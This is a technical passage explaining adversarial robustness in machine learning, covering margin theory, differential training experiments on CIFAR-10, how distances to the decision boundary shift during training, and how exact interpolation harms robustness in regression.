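The sum is the squared distance from the origin to the subspace that contains the data. For a low dimension to cause a small margin, the subspace therefore also has to lie a moderate distance from the origin, and the two classes have to be far from the origin compared with the gap between them. Subtracting the average of the two points from both would put them at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and gradient descent would then find the best boundary.

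Nar and colleagues derive the bound from the maximum-margin theorem, so the two are consistent. Both require separable data, a linear classifier, small steps and unlimited training. Gradient descent finds the boundary with the largest margin if the bias carries no penalty, for instance because that boundary passes through the origin. If that boundary needs a large bias, gradient descent can find one with a much smaller margin.

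For deep networks, the nearest equivalent is the theorem by Lyu and Li mentioned earlier. It covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the logits by a fixed power of that constant. Once the training loss is low enough, further training increases a smoothed version of the smallest logit margin divided by the weight norm raised to that power. Lyu and Li suggest that longer training could therefore improve robustness. But the weight norm only caps the local slope, so further training raises a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and the distance itself may not increase.

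### The aeroplane and horse experiment

Nar and colleagues applied their argument to the last hidden layer of a network, since the final layer is a linear classifier on that layer's features. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to distinguish aeroplanes from horses in CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer had 84 features, but their values varied in only two dimensions when training used gradient descent with momentum. With the Adam optimiser or batch normalisation, 20 dimensions captured almost all of the variation.

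One experiment compared a network trained with cross-entropy to one trained with "differential training", which takes pairs of images from opposite classes and penalises the squared difference between 1 and the gap in the network's outputs for the two images. Both networks classified every training image correctly. Test accuracy was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with differential training. On training images, PGD fooled the cross-entropy network with small perturbations but needed much larger ones to fool the other network. The same was true on test images, under both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

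Two networks can thus fit the same training images perfectly and differ greatly in robustness. The experiment doesn't establish that low-dimensional features cause the difference. Nar and colleagues' theorem about differential training uses a logistic loss on the pairs, but that loss didn't produce large distances in input space when they tried it on networks. A squared loss did. They suggest this may be because it leads gradient descent to networks with smaller Lipschitz constants. The experiment therefore changed both the pairing and the shape of the loss, and separating their effects would require training a network with squared loss on single images.

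### Distances over the course of training

Lowering the loss can't increase distances to the decision boundary indefinitely, because the distances between images are fixed. Suppose two images from different classes are 1 unit apart and the network classifies both with a margin of 2. Along the line between them, the difference between the two logits has to fall from 2 to −2, an average slope of 4. Raising both margins to 6 lowers both losses from 0.127 to 0.0025 but requires an average slope of 12. The two images' distances to the boundary still add up to at most 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly observe that larger margins require larger logit gradients to move images from one side of the boundary to the other.

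They also tracked robustness while training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, with varying amounts of adversarial training. In networks with little or no adversarial training, the cross-entropy loss on test images reached its minimum after about 40 to 50 epochs and then rose sharply, while test error kept falling. Adversarial vulnerability on the test images fell and rose with this loss. The networks were somewhat more accurate but much more vulnerable in the last 20 epochs than in the 20 epochs with the lowest test loss.

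The paper's introduction describes this as training beyond the minimum of the *training* loss, but its plots show that the minimum is in the test loss and that the training loss kept falling. The networks therefore became easier to attack on new images while both their training loss and their test error were improving.

On the training images, the average size of the loss gradient fell, and so did the increase in loss under attack. Both can happen without any gain in robustness, because a lower loss by itself shrinks the loss gradient. In the five-example model, raising the weight norm from 1 to 4 cuts the average loss gradient by 84% without changing any example's distance to the boundary. These measurements therefore don't show whether the boundary moved towards the training images or away from them.

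Mickisch and colleagues addressed this more directly in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* by estimating the distance from images to the decision boundary throughout training. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the boundary moved closer to the images as training went on, even in late epochs, when error rates were already low. Adversarial training appeared to prevent this.

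The average distance to the decision boundary can shrink early in training without any loss of useful robustness. A network that assigns nearly every image to the same class can have very large distances because few perturbations change its prediction, and those distances have to shrink somewhat as it learns to tell classes apart. The late epochs are stronger evidence against the idea that ordinary training keeps pushing the boundary away, because the networks were already accurate by then. However, these distances are averages, so some individual images may have moved farther from the boundary.

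### Exact fitting in regression

In regression, a model predicts a number instead of a class. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied models that interpolate, meaning that they fit every training target exactly or almost exactly. They measure robustness by the worst squared error an attacker can cause by moving a new input $X$ by at most $r$:

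$$R_r = \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|x' - X\| \leq r}\left(\hat f(x') - f^*(X)\right)^2$$

Here $\hat f$ is the fitted model and $f^*$ is the true average outcome for each input.

The training targets contain random noise, so a model that fits them exactly reproduces the noise at every training point. It can do this with narrow spikes that hardly affect its ordinary error, because a new input rarely lands on one. But an attacker who can move the input by a distance of up to $r$ can push it onto a nearby spike. With $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions, the number of spikes within reach is roughly proportional to $nr^d$. Peng and Yang prove that, while $nr^d$ is small, exact fitting increases the error under attack by an amount proportional to $nr^d$. Once $nr^d$ reaches about 1, the error under attack stops shrinking with more data, and beyond that it grows like $\log(nr^d)$.

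More data can therefore make an interpolating model less robust. In one simulation with $r = 0.1$, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points raised the adversarial error of an interpolating method from 1.23 to 2.25, while the error of a similar method that didn't interpolate fell from 0.19 to 0.12. Extra dimensions reduce the problem by spreading the points out. If 300 points are spread evenly and an attacker can change each input value by up to 0.05, the attacker can reach about 30 points in one dimension but only 0.00003 on average in seven.

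The theorem also covers looser fits. If a model is allowed to miss each target by up to a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, roughly the size of the largest noise values, fitting the data does not make the error shrink more slowly.

Peng and Yang trained a neural network to predict fuel economy using 300 of 392 car records, and repeated this with 100 random splits. When the network used only weight and horsepower, its median error was lowest at epoch 30 on unperturbed test cars and at epoch 20 under attack. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, as the training error continued to fall, the error on unperturbed cars rose from 0.595 to 0.681. With $r = 0.1$, the error under attack rose from 1.31 to 3.04. The increase was less pronounced when the network used all the available features.

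Robustness therefore peaked well before the training error reached zero. Peng and Yang conclude that a network that fits its training data exactly cannot achieve the best possible robustness, whatever its architecture. Their conclusion applies to regression with noisy targets, and classification differs in three relevant ways.

- **The target:** Squared error has a finite target, so doubling the outputs of a well-fitted regression model makes its loss worse. Cross-entropy has no finite target, so a classifier's loss can fall through rescaling alone.
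- **The measure of harm:** Any change in a regression output can add to the error. A classifier's output can change considerably without changing the class, and adversarial distance has no direct equivalent in regression unless someone chooses how large a change counts.
- **The noise:** Regression targets usually contain some noise at every point, but most classification labels are correct.

Fitting wrong labels can have a similar effect to the spikes. Suppose an attacker can move an input onto any of 30 training points, and 2% of the labels are wrong. On average, 0.6 of those points are mislabelled, and if the classifier has fitted them all, moving the input onto a mislabelled one can change the prediction. If every label is correct and the classes are well separated, a classifier can fit the training data perfectly without bringing the decision boundary closer to the examples.
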